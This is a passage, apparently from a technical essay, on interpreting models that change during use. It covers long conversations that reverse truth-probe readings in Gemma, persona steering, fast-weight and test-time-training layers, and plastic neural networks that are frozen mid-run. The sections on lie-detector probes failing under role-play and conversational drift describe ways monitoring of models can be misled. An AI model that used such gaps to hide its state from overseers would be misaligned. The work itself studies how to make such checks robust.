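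Stories had far less effect. After Gemma had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin hardly changed. It changed somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares the tested model's name. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of its context. These results come from a small set of conversations and only two concepts.

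The effect of steering could also reverse during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues steered Gemma along a different direction, taken from the activations just before the model answers, which predicts whether it will say yes. In an empty prompt, pushing along this direction made Gemma more inclined to say yes to the chakra questions. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it more inclined to say no. In the consciousness conversation, the push had much the same effect before and after, so a steering method that still works after one long conversation can fail after another. The test doesn't show whether the factuality direction affects the answers, because that direction comes from a later token.

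### Words that move to fit the prompt

Context can also rearrange a model's representations of ordinary words. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a grid and took a random walk across it, writing down each word they reached. They gave the list to Llama-3.1-8B, which had to predict one of the last word's neighbours on the grid. They then averaged the activations for each word over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions of greatest variation. With a long enough walk, the plot looked like the grid. In another test, the words stood on a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The representations of these two words were close together in layer 6 but far apart in layer 26.

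To measure the change, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Suppose that A, B and C stand in a line and that a single number represents each. If the numbers are 0, 5 and 1, the energy is 25 + 16 = 41, counting each link once. If they move to 0, 1 and 2, it falls to 2. (Giving every word the same vector would bring it to zero, but the words stayed distinct in the plots.) In Llama, the energy fell as the walk got longer and reached its minimum shortly before the predictions began to improve quickly.

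The improvement didn't follow the curve expected if the model only copied neighbours it had already seen, though copying does seem to play a part. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks from two graphs and found both layouts in the activations at once, in perpendicular directions. The results of their interventions on the activations are consistent with the model both inferring the graph structure and copying earlier transitions as induction heads do.

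The old arrangement sometimes remains when a new one forms. Llama already represents the days of the week as a circle, and Park and colleagues shuffled the days onto a new ring. The two main directions of variation still showed the normal week, while the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. A probe that read only the main directions would have missed the new ring, even though the model learned to predict well from it. Researchers could also find a new representation and wrongly assume that the model can use it flexibly. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) replicated the rearrangement in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models and found that they often couldn't do so.

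### One variable for context and steering

If context and steering both act on the state, a single quantity might describe their combined effect. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) treats this quantity as the model's belief that a certain concept applies. In the main experiments, the concepts were five personas, including a psychopath and a moral nihilist. The prompt contained up to 128 examples, written as if the model had been asked whether it would say something and had answered as the persona would.

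By Bayes' rule, the log odds of the persona are its log odds before any examples plus the evidence from the examples. Bigelow and colleagues assume that each further example adds a little less than the last, and that steering adds an amount proportional to its strength. This gives

log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where o is the odds that the next answer fits the persona, m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The starting log odds b and the constants a, γ and α come from fitting the formula to the model's answers. The persona takes over when log o passes zero, which happens at

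N\* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

For example, with a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the crossover without steering comes after 16 examples. With m = 1 it comes after 4, and with m = −1 after 36.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Predicted and observed crossover points had a correlation of 0.97. But you need measurements for a persona before you can predict anything about it, and the formula is fitted to averages over many prompts, not to single answers. It also holds only for moderate steering. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

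The formula is a rare success in analysing a model that keeps learning as a fixed recurrent system. It replaces the cache of a long prompt with one number and predicts how each further example will change that number. It does this for prompts in which every example supports the same conclusion, and few conversations are like that.

It also explains why the same steering can have a large effect at one point and a small one at another. With the constants above, steering at m = 1 raises the persona's probability from 0.02 to 0.12 before any examples, from 0.50 to 0.88 after 16, and from 0.98 to just under 1 after 64. It can't produce the reversal that Lampinen and colleagues found, because a is constant and steering therefore always works in the same direction. The two teams' results don't contradict each other, because they steered along different kinds of direction, but a single belief variable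 with a fixed a can't describe steering in general.

If the cache carries over between turns, keys and values computed from steered activations stay in the state while steering continues. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested this over 20 turns on Qwen3-8B. With the difference-of-averages method, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended concept fell from 36% to 10%, as the model got stuck repeating itself. With the paper's own method, the share fell from 93% to 80%.

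### Whether the direction changed its meaning

The reversal in the chakras conversation has two possible explanations. The model may have begun to encode truth differently, so that the old direction now represents something else. Or the direction may still track what it always did, which was never quite truth but perhaps what is true within the role the model is playing.

A made-up probe shows how the second could happen. Let t be 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, let r be 1 if the answer fits the model's role and −1 if it doesn't, and let the probe's score be 0.4t + 0.6r. An ordinary assistant's role is to answer truthfully, so with an empty prompt t and r agree. True answers score 1 and false ones −1, so the probe appears to detect truth perfectly. If the model instead plays a spiritual guide who makes false claims, a true answer has t = 1 and r = −1 and scores −0.2, while a false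 one scores 0.2. The probe now scores false answers higher than true ones, though the model encodes t and r exactly as before.

Lampinen and colleagues lean towards role-play as the explanation, which fits the swings during the argument and the weak effect of stories, where the fiction is explicit. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) provides separate evidence that long conversations shift a model's role. It measured three models along a direction associated with their usual assistant persona and found that they drifted away from that persona most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, while coding conversations generally stayed stable. Length alone is a poor explanation for the reversal, because the results for the general questions were correct at the end of the same conversations.

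To distinguish the two readings, you would put true and false answers into the same late context and look for one fixed direction that separates them both there and in an empty prompt. If that direction exists, truth is still encoded where it was, and the old probe was also picking up something else. If it doesn't exist but a new probe fitted in the late context works, the encoding has moved. The new probe has to work on general and topic questions together, because on topic questions alone it could succeed just by flipping its sign.

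Part of this experiment exists for short prompts, thanks to von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. For each question they took the true answer that the model gives as an ordinary assistant and the false one that it gives in character. They then placed both after the same character prompt, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the prompt. Their measure is the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is complete reversal. For Llama 3.3 70B, the results include:

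| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Simple facts stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Simple facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The team's own probe, in the last row, also stayed above 0.9 on two Gemma models. A fixed direction for truth, as the ordinary assistant would judge it, therefore persists through this kind of role-play. Many older probes were partly tracking other things. All but one scored below chance when the right answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it.

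Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found a similar result with historical figures. For example, when Llama 3.3 70B played Darwin, falsehoods that Darwin would have accepted scored slightly closer to true than falsehoods he would have rejected, but they still scored as false. It made no significant difference whether the statement appeared in the user's message or the model's own.

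This evidence favours the second reading but leaves one result from Lampinen and colleagues unexplained. They had also fitted their more robust probe to questions with instructions to answer wrongly, yet it still reversed on Gemma 3 27B, one of the models on which von Klinski's probe kept working. Lampinen's conversations were longer and covered different topics, and the two probes read different tokens. Any of these differences could explain the result. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single-turn conversations and leave longer ones to future work. Applying their probe to each turn of the chakras conversation would test directly whether it also reverses.

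### Checking an interpretation along the whole path

Whichever reading is right, Gemma applied the same update rule F at every token. An interpretation is a separate function that translates the state into a claim such as "this answer is true". Even though F is fixed, that translation may be wrong for states on which nobody has tested it. When Mikulik and colleagues compared recurrent networks with optimal players, they required the translation between the two to hold after every input, and an interpretation of a conversation has to meet the same requirement. The belief formula partly meets it, because it predicts its own next value and researchers can check that prediction. They have to keep testing a truth probe as the conversation continues, because it makes no prediction about the next turn.

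Rechecking a probe has to include questions with known answers on the conversation's topic. At the end of the chakras conversation, Gemma still answered 95% of the general questions correctly and the probe still worked on them, yet it got every chakra question wrong. A recheck using only general questions would have missed the problem. Topic-specific questions are hard to prepare, though, when a user can bring up anything.

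## Layers whose memory is a set of weights rewritten while reading

Gemma's weights stayed the same throughout the conversations that reversed its probe readings. Some newer layers rewrite a set of weights as the model reads and use those weights as memory. The hardware actually changes these weights, whereas in an ordinary transformer a context can be treated as equivalent to a weight change that is never made. A second set of weights controls the rewriting and stays frozen, so a model built from such layers is still a fixed recurrent system.

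These layers look promising for inspecting a learner, because the update formula is known and the memory can be copied. How much you can read from them depends on whether the memory is a single matrix or a small network.

### A matrix as a memory

Irie and Gershman, in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, describe a whole family of these layers as pairs of networks. The weights of the slow network are fixed after training. From each token's vector x, it computes a query, a key and a value, just as an attention layer does:

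q = Qx, k = Kx, v = Vx

The fast network is a matrix M, which starts at zero. The layer writes to M by adding the product of the value and the key, and reads from it by multiplying it by the query:

M(t) = M(t−1) + v(t)k(t)ᵀ

y(t) = M(t)q(t)

The matrix vkᵀ contains each entry of v multiplied by each entry of k. Multiplying it by q gives v(k·q), so a query q that resembles the key k returns the value v, scaled by k·q.

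This is equivalent to linear attention, the softmax-free kind used in the regression experiments. Linear attention outputs Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q), which equals (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q, and the sum in brackets is M. The layer can therefore discard each key and value once it has added their outer product to M, so its state never grows. With keys and values of 128 components, M has 16,384 entries, as many numbers as an ordinary attention head's cache holds after 64 tokens.

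Irie and Gershman point out that without softmax, even an unlimited cache is no more powerful than this one matrix. Softmax lets a query pick out one key among thousands, and transformers still beat fast-weight layers by a large margin at precise retrieval.

### Two keys that overlap

A small example shows what goes wrong. Let the values be single numbers, so that M is a row of two entries. The first token has the key (1, 0) and the value 2. The second has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 5. Adding both products gives

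M = 2(1, 0) + 5(0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4)

Reading with the first key returns 5 instead of 2, and reading with the second returns 5×0.6 + 4×0.8 = 6.2 instead of 5. The keys overlap (their dot product is 0.6), so each reading includes 0.6 times the other value. With perpendicular keys, both readings would be right. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) points out that the additive rule also fails to check what the memory already returns for a key. If the first pair came twice in a row, the memory would then return 4 for it instead of 2.

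The delta rule does check. It reads the memory with the new key, subtracts the result from the new value, and writes only the difference:

M(t) = M(t−1) + η(v − M(t−1)k)kᵀ

The slow network computes the learning rate η for each token. In one dimension, the weight update is the same as the one-weight learner's, with the key as the input and the value as the right answer.

With η = 1, the first token again makes the memory (2, 0). For the second key this returns 1.2, so the error is 3.8, and

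M = (2, 0) + 3.8(0.6, 0.8) = (4.28, 3.04)

The second key now returns exactly 5, as it should, but the first wrongly returns 4.28. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (Zhang, Ta and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition for an exact correction as η = 1/‖k‖², which is 1 here because the keys have length 1.

The memory (2, 4.75) would return both values correctly, so there is enough space for both pairs. If the two pairs kept repeating, the delta rule would approach that memory. The first value's error would fall from 2.28 to 0.82 after another pass, and each later pass would multiply it by the same factor of 0.36. But the layer usually reads a text only once. A layer called MesaNet avoids this problem by solving for the best memory over all the pairs so far, which takes more computation than a single step.

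### What happens to older entries

Rearranging the delta rule separates the old memory from the new entry:

M(t) = M(t−1)(I − ηkkᵀ) + ηvkᵀ

where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. In the example, the first term turns (2, 0) into (1.28, −0.96), and the second adds (3, 4). When the first key returns 4.28, then, 1.28 comes from the first token and 3 from the second.

The first term also lets the layer do computations that the additive rule can't. Suppose the memory holds a single number, and a token arrives with key 1, value 0 and learning rate 2. The rule then multiplies the memory by 1 − 2 = −1. If the memory starts positive and the layer does this at every 1 in a string of bits, the memory is positive after an even number of ones and negative after an odd number. Its sign therefore gives the string's parity, which transformers can't compute without writing out intermediate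 steps. According to Irie and Gershman, layers that add to the memory or only shrink it fail at such tasks, while DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule, can do them.

Most recent designs combine one of the two writing rules with some way of shrinking the old memory:

| Layer | What happens to the old memory | What the layer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | stays the same | vkᵀ |
| RetNet | shrinks by a constant factor | vkᵀ |
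| Mamba-2 | shrinks by a factor computed from the token | vkᵀ |
| DeltaNet | stays the same | η(v − Mk)kᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet | shrinks by a factor computed from the token | η(v − Mk)kᵀ |

*Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) gives erasing and writing separate controls. In all of these designs, M is the state, and F consists of the update formula and the frozen weights that produce the keys, values and rates.

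### Gradient steps on a small network

A matrix can store only a linear relation between keys and values. Test-time training layers replace it with a small network g, usually an MLP, and treat each key and value as a training example. They take a gradient step on the squared error and then read with the query:

ℓ = ‖g(k; W(t−1)) − v‖²

W(t) = W(t−1) − η∇ℓ(W(t−1))

y(t) = g(q; W(t))

The gradient ∇ℓ gives how fast the error rises as each weight increases, so subtracting it reduces the error. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) note in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* that simpler layers are special cases of this update. If g only multiplies the key by a matrix, the gradient step is the delta rule. If every gradient is also computed at the starting weights instead of the current ones, the result is linear attention.

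A test-time training layer is recurrent in the same sense as the others. Its state is the weights of g and any optimiser momentum, and its gradient formula never changes.

Taking a gradient step for every token is slow because each step has to wait for the one before. Practical versions compute the gradients for a whole chunk of text using the weights from the start of the chunk. The fast weights then contain nothing from the current chunk, so designers add sliding-window attention, which lets the model look back over the last few thousand tokens.

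### A model that trains on its own prompt

Tandon's team went on to drop the key-and-value exercise. Their model, TTT-E2E, trains on its prompt by predicting each next token, the same task it had in ordinary training. After each batch of b tokens, it updates its weights by

W(i) = W(i−1) − (η/b) Σ ∇ℓₜ(W(i−1))

where ℓₜ is the prediction error on token t and the sum runs over the batch. In the main experiments, b is about 1,000 tokens and the attention window covers 8,000. Only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks change. Each of those blocks also has a second, frozen MLP to protect what the model learned in training. When the model generates text, it trains on its own words too, as soon as they fill a batch.

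Each sequence begins from the same starting weights W(0), and training chooses W(0) so that the model predicts well after its updates. In a toy model without attention, updating ordinarily trained weights barely helped, but updating weights trained to be updated worked almost as well as full attention. The frozen starting weights therefore contain much of the ability to learn from a prompt.

The state of this model includes the current fast weights, the tokens waiting for the next update, and the keys and values in the attention window. Some of those keys and values depend on earlier versions of the weights, unless the program recomputes them.

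Tandon and colleagues trained models of up to three billion parameters and tested them on books. As the context grew to 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E kept its small advantage over full attention in predicting text, while Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet fell behind. It also processed a prompt of that length 2.7 times faster than full attention. But its advantage already appears in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so the advantage there must come from the starting weights. They suggest that these weights can specialise in the present batch because later updates will prepare the model for later text. Training at a context of 8,000 tokens took 3.4 times as long as for full attention.

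Looking up a detail went much worse. The team hid a passkey in a long text and asked for it back. These are the shares of passkeys that three of the models found, by length of text in thousands of tokens:

| Model | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Sliding window only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| TTT-E2E | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

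A model that could find the passkey only in its last 8,000 tokens would succeed half the time at 16,000, a quarter of the time at 32,000, and so on. Both lower rows follow that pattern closely. The updates made the model better at predicting books but stored nothing that helped it find the passkey.

### Finer updates and a shared memory

*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) tries to recover what chunks lose. It still computes all of a chunk's gradients at the starting weights, but gives each token its own learning rate, momentum and decay. An exact formula then yields the weights at the end of the chunk without stepping through it. For example, take three tokens with a learning rate of 1, momentum of 0.5 and no decay, and let G₁, G₂ and G₃ be the changes their gradients call for. If no momentum carries over from earlier text, the weights change by

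1.75G₁ + 1.5G₂ + G₃

because momentum repeats half of each change at the next step. LaCT, an earlier chunk method, would weight all three equally.

In models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, the new method matched earlier ones at predicting text and did better at retrieval. It found over 90% of passkeys in texts eight times as long as its training texts. So not every model with nonlinear fast weights fails as TTT-E2E does, although finding a passkey is one of the easier retrieval tasks.

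In the designs so far, each layer writes to a memory of its own. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Test-Time Training*, let all layers share one pool of small networks. After each chunk of 4,096 tokens, the program adds up the contributions from all the layers and makes one update. Something that a late layer writes in one chunk can then reach an early layer in the next. They write the whole model as

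S(c) = f_θ(S(c−1), C(c))

where C(c) is the chunk and S(c) contains the fast weights, the optimiser's buffers and the attention caches. This is the equation of a fixed recurrent system, with a chunk as its step. The slow weights θ don't change during use, and the fast weights return to a learned starting value between sequences.

Sharing raised the average score on RULER, a set of retrieval tests, without increasing total memory. For a model with 124 million parameters, the score rose from 12.8% to 15.5%, close to full attention's 16.5%. For one with 760 million, it rose from 25.7% to 27.9%, well below full attention's 34.2%. On inputs longer than the training length of 32,000 tokens, every fixed-memory model in the comparison fell to the retrieval level of the sliding window alone.

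### What trained fast weights seem to do

Good performance doesn't show what a model has stored in its fast weights, so Cai and colleagues blocked writes to those weights to test how much their trained models depend on them. In the smaller language model, this raised the average prediction error by 0.008, compared with a total of about 3. On ordinary text, then, the memory added very little to what the attention window provided.

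The effect was clearer in a model that draws an object from a new angle. Attention in this model covers one view at a time, so information from earlier views has to pass through the fast weights. Stopping layer 3 from reading what layer 8 had written reduced image quality by 0.69 decibels, while stopping any layer from reading its own writes reduced it by at most 0.06 decibels. These tests show which routes the information takes but don't identify its content.

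Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, questioned whether such layers store keys and values at all. In one experiment, they retrained models with the sign of every inner gradient reversed, so that each update made the match between keys and values worse. In another, they read the memory with keys instead of queries. Neither change made much difference:

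| Version | Language model, perplexity (lower is better) | Image classifier, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 79.34% |
| Reversed gradients | 16.19 | 79.61% |
| Keys instead of queries | 16.18 | 79.18% |

More inner gradient steps at test time fitted the keys and values better but made the models perform worse. In a view-synthesis model, the queries were also distributed quite differently from the keys, so the layers read with vectors unlike those they wrote with. Liu and colleagues conclude that these layers mix information from past tokens in a learned way rather than storing key-value pairs.

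I find the evidence against the usual labels stronger than the evidence against storage. The inner loss of the language model in the table rewards a large product between the layer's output and the value, so reversing the gradient is the same as reversing the sign of the value, and training can compensate by reversing V. In the two-key example, writing the values −2 and −5 with the opposite sign would give the same memory (5, 4). Reading with a key can also retrieve what the layer stored under similar keys. And extra inner steps produce memories that the slow weights weren't trained on, so worse performance needn't mean that the memory was useless. The experiments do show that you can't work out what a trained layer stores from the name of its loss function.

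Another approach is to measure the matrix itself. *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (2026) tracks the effective rank of the fast weights in Qwen-Next, a large language model, as it reads. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions the matrix uses. The heads fall into two functional groups by this measure. The paper also proves that the rank can't exceed the number of tokens read or the number of dimensions d, whichever is smaller. A head can keep at most d keys perpendicular, so with more than d keys, some must overlap, as they did in the example. Rank measures how many directions are in use, but not which facts or words they represent. No one appears to have published a study that reads such content from the fast weights of a trained language model.

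### What each part can tell you

You can learn how the layer writes from its slow weights. In the first layer of a linear attention model, an earlier token z adds Vz(Kz·Qx) to the output at a later token x. You can tabulate this for every pair of tokens from the slow weights, much as researchers did for induction heads. In DeltaNet, a slow-weight vector also sets each token's learning rate, so you could list the tokens that a first-layer head writes most strongly. Later layers are harder to analyse because their inputs depend on the context.

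The fast weights show what the memory would now return for any key, but not which text produced them. The matrix (5, 4) could also come from storing 5 under the key (1, 0) and 4 under (0, 1). You need the slow weights to tell which words a key belongs to.

If you have the text as well, you can work out the contents of a linear memory exactly. For the delta rule starting from zero, M is a sum with one term per token. Each term is that token's original entry ηvkᵀ multiplied by the factor (I − ηkkᵀ) of every later token. These factors don't depend on M, so if the keys, values and rates stay the same, deleting a token removes only its own term. Without the first token of the example, the memory would be (3, 4), and the first key would return 3, which is 4.28 minus 1.28.

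Liu and colleagues derive a similar sum for nonlinear networks whose last layer is linear and has no bias. With φᵢ for the earlier layers of the inner network after i updates, the output is

y(t) = φₜ₊₁(qₜ)(W₀ + Σ φᵢ(kᵢ)ᵀgᵢ)

where W₀ is the starting value of the last layer, and gᵢ is the change in the network's output that step i calls for. It looks like linear attention, but φᵢ and gᵢ depend on all the updates before them. To get their values, you have to replay the updates from the starting weights, in order. Deleting one token changes every later term, so you would have to replay the rest without it to measure its effect.

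The chunk formula reduces this work a little, since it gives each token's contribution to an update once you know the weights at the start of the chunk. Designers can also choose a layer that is easier to analyse. When Liu and colleagues simplified test-time training layers to standard linear attention, the language model's perplexity rose by only 0.87 points.

### Carrying the memory into the next session

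TTT-E2E and the shared-memory model each start every sequence from the same fast weights, so a developer can test them from the state in which every user's session will begin. A user may type something the developer never tried, but nothing from earlier sessions can affect the result.

There are reasons to stop resetting the weights. Tandon and colleagues describe earlier work in which a robot learning from its video stream improved much more when its weights were not reset. McDermott, Heath and Parhi (2026) argue in *Lifelong In-Context Learning with Transformers Requires Parametric Forms of Attention* that a model needs memories of this kind to use a lifetime of context on fixed hardware, but that current versions have too little capacity or take too much computation to update. If a model did keep its fast weights between sessions, this would differ little in practice from a lasting change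 to its stored weights.

A test from the original starting state would then cover only the user's first session. Suppose a user's earlier sessions leave the memory at (5, 4), and the next one stores 2 under the key (1, 0). With the additive rule, the memory becomes (7, 4) and returns 7 for that key. A fresh copy of the layer would return 2. The layer is also no longer equivalent to attention over the current text, since Zhang and colleagues note that this equivalence holds only when the memory starts at zero.

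For linear memories, you can calculate how long the past will matter. Suppose two copies of a layer receive the same keys, values and rates but start with different memories, and D is the difference between those memories. With linear attention, D never changes. In Mamba-2, every token multiplies D by the shrinking factor. If that factor were always 0.99, less than a ten-thousandth of D would remain after 1,000 tokens. With the delta rule, D becomes D(I − ηkkᵀ), so only the part along the new key changes. In the example, a step of 1 with the key (1, 0) turns the difference (5, 4) into (0, 4). The layer now returns 2 for that key, as a fresh copy would, but it still returns 4 for the key (0, 1), where a fresh copy returns 0. That old entry stays until a new key overlaps with (0, 1).

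These formulas apply to one layer at a time. In a full model, a difference in one layer's output changes the keys and values in the layers above, so the two copies can diverge again. If the inner network is nonlinear, even a single layer has no such formula. You have to run both copies on the same text and compare their outputs, which may not match on other text even if they match on that one.

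## What happens when a network is frozen while its connections are still changing

You can also test a snapshot by copying the learning system, switching off learning in the copy, and running both from the same state to see how long they behave alike.

The frozen copy and the original network match exactly at the moment of copying. After that, the copy's activity evolves under constant weights, while the original's weights keep changing. In one well-studied random network, the copy's activity eventually settles to a steady state, but the original's never does.

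### A random network that keeps changing its connections

Clark and Abbott (2024), in *Theory of Coupled Neuronal-Synaptic Dynamics*, studied a network of N units that are all connected to each other. Each unit has a level xᵢ and an output φᵢ = tanh(xᵢ), which lies between −1 and 1. Two equations govern the network:

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ (Jᵢⱼ + Aᵢⱼ)φⱼ

p dAᵢⱼ/dt = −Aᵢⱼ + (k/N)φᵢφⱼ

In the first equation, a unit's level fades unless input from the other units sustains it. Each connection has a constant part J, drawn at random, and a changing part A. In the second equation, activity pushes A up when the two units' outputs have the same sign and down when they have opposite signs. A also fades towards zero. This rule is a form of Hebbian plasticity, which strengthens connections between units that are active together.

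The number k sets the strength of the plasticity, and a negative k reverses it. The number p is the ratio of the time A takes to fade to the time a unit's level takes. In most of the examples p is 2.5, so the connections are only a little slower than the units. The number g sets the spread of the random connections. Without plasticity, a very large network falls silent if g is below 1 and is chaotic if g is above 1, meaning that two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different activity.

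The units and their changing connections together form a fixed recurrent system in continuous time. Its state consists of the levels of the N units and the strengths of the N² connections, or just over a million numbers for 1,000 units. Its rule consists of the two equations and the constant J.

Clark and Abbott use mean-field theory to reduce this to a single typical unit. A unit's input through J is a sum of many small random contributions, so in a very large network it acts like noise with a bell-curve distribution. The noise comes from units that are statistically like the one receiving it, so it must vary over time in the same way as that unit's own output. To solve for C(τ), the average product of a unit's outputs at two moments τ apart, they start with a guess. They generate noise to match, run one unit on it and measure C(τ) again, repeating until C(τ) stops changing.

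Plasticity gives the typical unit one more input, with the integral running over all past times τ:

(k/p) ∫ e^(−τ/p) C(τ) φ(t − τ) dτ

This feeds each unit its own past outputs, giving more weight to recent ones and to those from times when the whole network was in a similar state. A positive k therefore pulls each unit towards its past outputs, which slows the activity.

The theory agrees closely with simulations. It replaces a million numbers with a single curve, which describes the statistics of a typical large network but can't predict what a particular unit will do next.

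### Stopping the plasticity

Clark and Abbott then let the network run, held A constant from some moment on, and watched the units. With g = 2.25 and p = 2.5, the result depended on k:

| Strength of plasticity k | What the units did once A stopped changing |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | stayed chaotic, with no trace of their state at the halt |
| 1.2 | stayed chaotic, but fluctuated around their state at the halt |
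| 1.55 | settled to a stable point near their state at the halt |

Clark and Abbott call the last case freezable chaos. To check that the resting point was stable, they disturbed the units and later held them near zero for a while. Both times the activity returned to the same pattern. When they let A change again, the chaos resumed, and a second halt created a new resting point near the state the network had reached by then. They propose this as a mechanism for working memory, because halting the plasticity can store any state the network is in. The stored copy is imperfect, since the resting point resembles the states that would have come just after the halt more than the state at the halt itself.

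A control experiment shows that the resting point depends on the relation between the changing connections, A, and the constant ones, J. After halting A, Clark and Abbott shuffled the entries of J, which kept their statistics but broke their relation to A. The units became chaotic, whereas they should have settled at a different resting point if that relation didn't matter. Once A could change again, it adapted to the shuffled J, and halting it again produced a stable resting point. Inspecting A or J alone would therefore not reveal where the frozen network comes to rest.

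### Why the running network never rests there

In freezable chaos, the connections at any moment give the units a stable resting point. The running network doesn't settle there because that point moves as the connections change.

A single unit can show the same effect. Suppose it receives a constant input of 1 through a connection w, and its output x is subtracted from w at each step:

x(t+1) = w(t)

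w(t+1) = w(t) − x(t)

If we freeze w at 1, x becomes 1 in one step and stays there, wherever it started. If w can change and both x and w start at 1, x repeats the cycle 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0. Freezing w at any point in this cycle gives a system with a stable resting point at x = w. The full system, where w keeps changing, has only one resting point, x = w = 0, and never reaches it from this start.

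To tell whether a snapshot's resting point is also a resting point of the running system, you need the rule by which the connections change, because the units can come to rest in a frozen copy either way. In Clark and Abbott's network, A stops changing only if every Aᵢⱼ equals (k/N)φᵢφⱼ. With stronger plasticity, such as g = 2 and k = 2.25, simulated networks are chaotic for a while, then settle into a state that meets this condition and stay at rest with plasticity still running.

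Even if A stays constant, the state may be unstable once the connections can respond to a small disturbance. The method researchers use to find fixed points in trained recurrent networks also tests their stability, but with the weights held constant. Clark and Abbott instead computed the Jacobian of the whole system, including the connections. Along most of its N + N² directions, disturbances decay at the plasticity's own rate, which leaves 2N directions to examine. Under strong Hebbian plasticity, these split into a fast group that mainly involves the units and a slow group that mainly involves the connections. Disturbances die out along the fast directions but grow along some of the slow ones, and this growth drives the chaos. Halting the plasticity removes the growing directions, so an analysis of the frozen network can't detect them.

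### When freezing is a good approximation

If the weights change far more slowly than the activity settles, you can analyse the system as a series of fixed networks. *How Gibbs distributions may naturally arise from synaptic adaptation mechanisms* (2008) builds this into its model by holding the weights constant for many steps of activity, updating them once, and then repeating the process with the new weights.

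For example, suppose a unit follows x(t+1) = w·x(t) + 1. With w fixed, x settles at 1/(1 − w), which is 2 for w = 0.5 and 2.5 for w = 0.6. If x starts at 2 and w rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.6 over 1,000 steps, x stays within 0.002 of the value predicted by a snapshot with the current w. With enough snapshots, you can therefore describe the whole run accurately.

Now remove the constant input, so that x(t+1) = w·x(t), and let w drift from 0.9 to 1.1. Below 1, x shrinks towards zero, and above 1 it grows without limit. Suppose x starts at 1,000 and w rises by 0.001 per step:

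| Weight reached | x in the running system | What a snapshot at this weight predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 | x shrinks by 10% per step, towards zero |
| 1.0 | about 5.4 | x stays the same |
| 1.1 | about 647 | x grows by 10% per step, without limit |

The pair (x, w) follows one fixed rule, which multiplies x by w and adds 0.001 to w. That rule predicts the entire course of x, including its fall to 5.4 and its recovery, which no single snapshot can describe.

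Any steady drift in w, however slow, eventually becomes too fast for the approximation, because the settling time grows without limit as w approaches 1. A disturbance halves in about 7 steps at w = 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. If w rose ten times more slowly, x would fall to about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ before it began to grow. The snapshots give the right direction of change on each side of 1, but you need the history to know how large x is.

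The same difficulty can arise when the connections have a long time constant. Clark and Abbott found that with weak plasticity and a large p, the units fluctuate so quickly that the effect of the plasticity averages out. Stronger plasticity slows the units, so their activity leaves a stronger trace in the connections, which slows the units further. In a network of 800 units with g = 2, k = 1.1 and p = 45, the activity switched between a fast state and a slow one. In the slow state, the units change even more slowly than the connections, so a large p alone doesn't justify treating the connections as constant.

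Some biological connections change as fast as neural activity does. *Stochastic Models of Neural Plasticity* (2021) justifies separating the timescales of activity and connection changes for long-term plasticity, whose effect on connection strengths is slow and delayed, but notes that the separation fails for short-term plasticity. In *The Neuron vs the Synapse*, a commentary on Clark and Abbott's work, Dahmen writes that most earlier theories had assumed this separation.

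### Frozen rhythms and stored memories

Freezing can also leave a network oscillating indefinitely. In *Learning limit cycles via Hebbian synaptic plasticity*, Fournier, Spallanzani and Urbani (2026) drove a related random system with a periodic input while Hebbian plasticity was running, then switched both off. If the input and the plasticity were strong enough, the system kept oscillating by itself, with a period slightly different from the input's. If only the input was switched off, the oscillation eventually died out. The frozen copy therefore keeps a rhythm that the running system would lose, provided the plasticity is halted before the oscillation dies out.

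Averaging over many networks can also hide the rhythm. In simulations with 1,024 units, every frozen network settled into a cycle, but the periods differed, so the oscillations gradually cancelled out when Fournier and colleagues averaged them.

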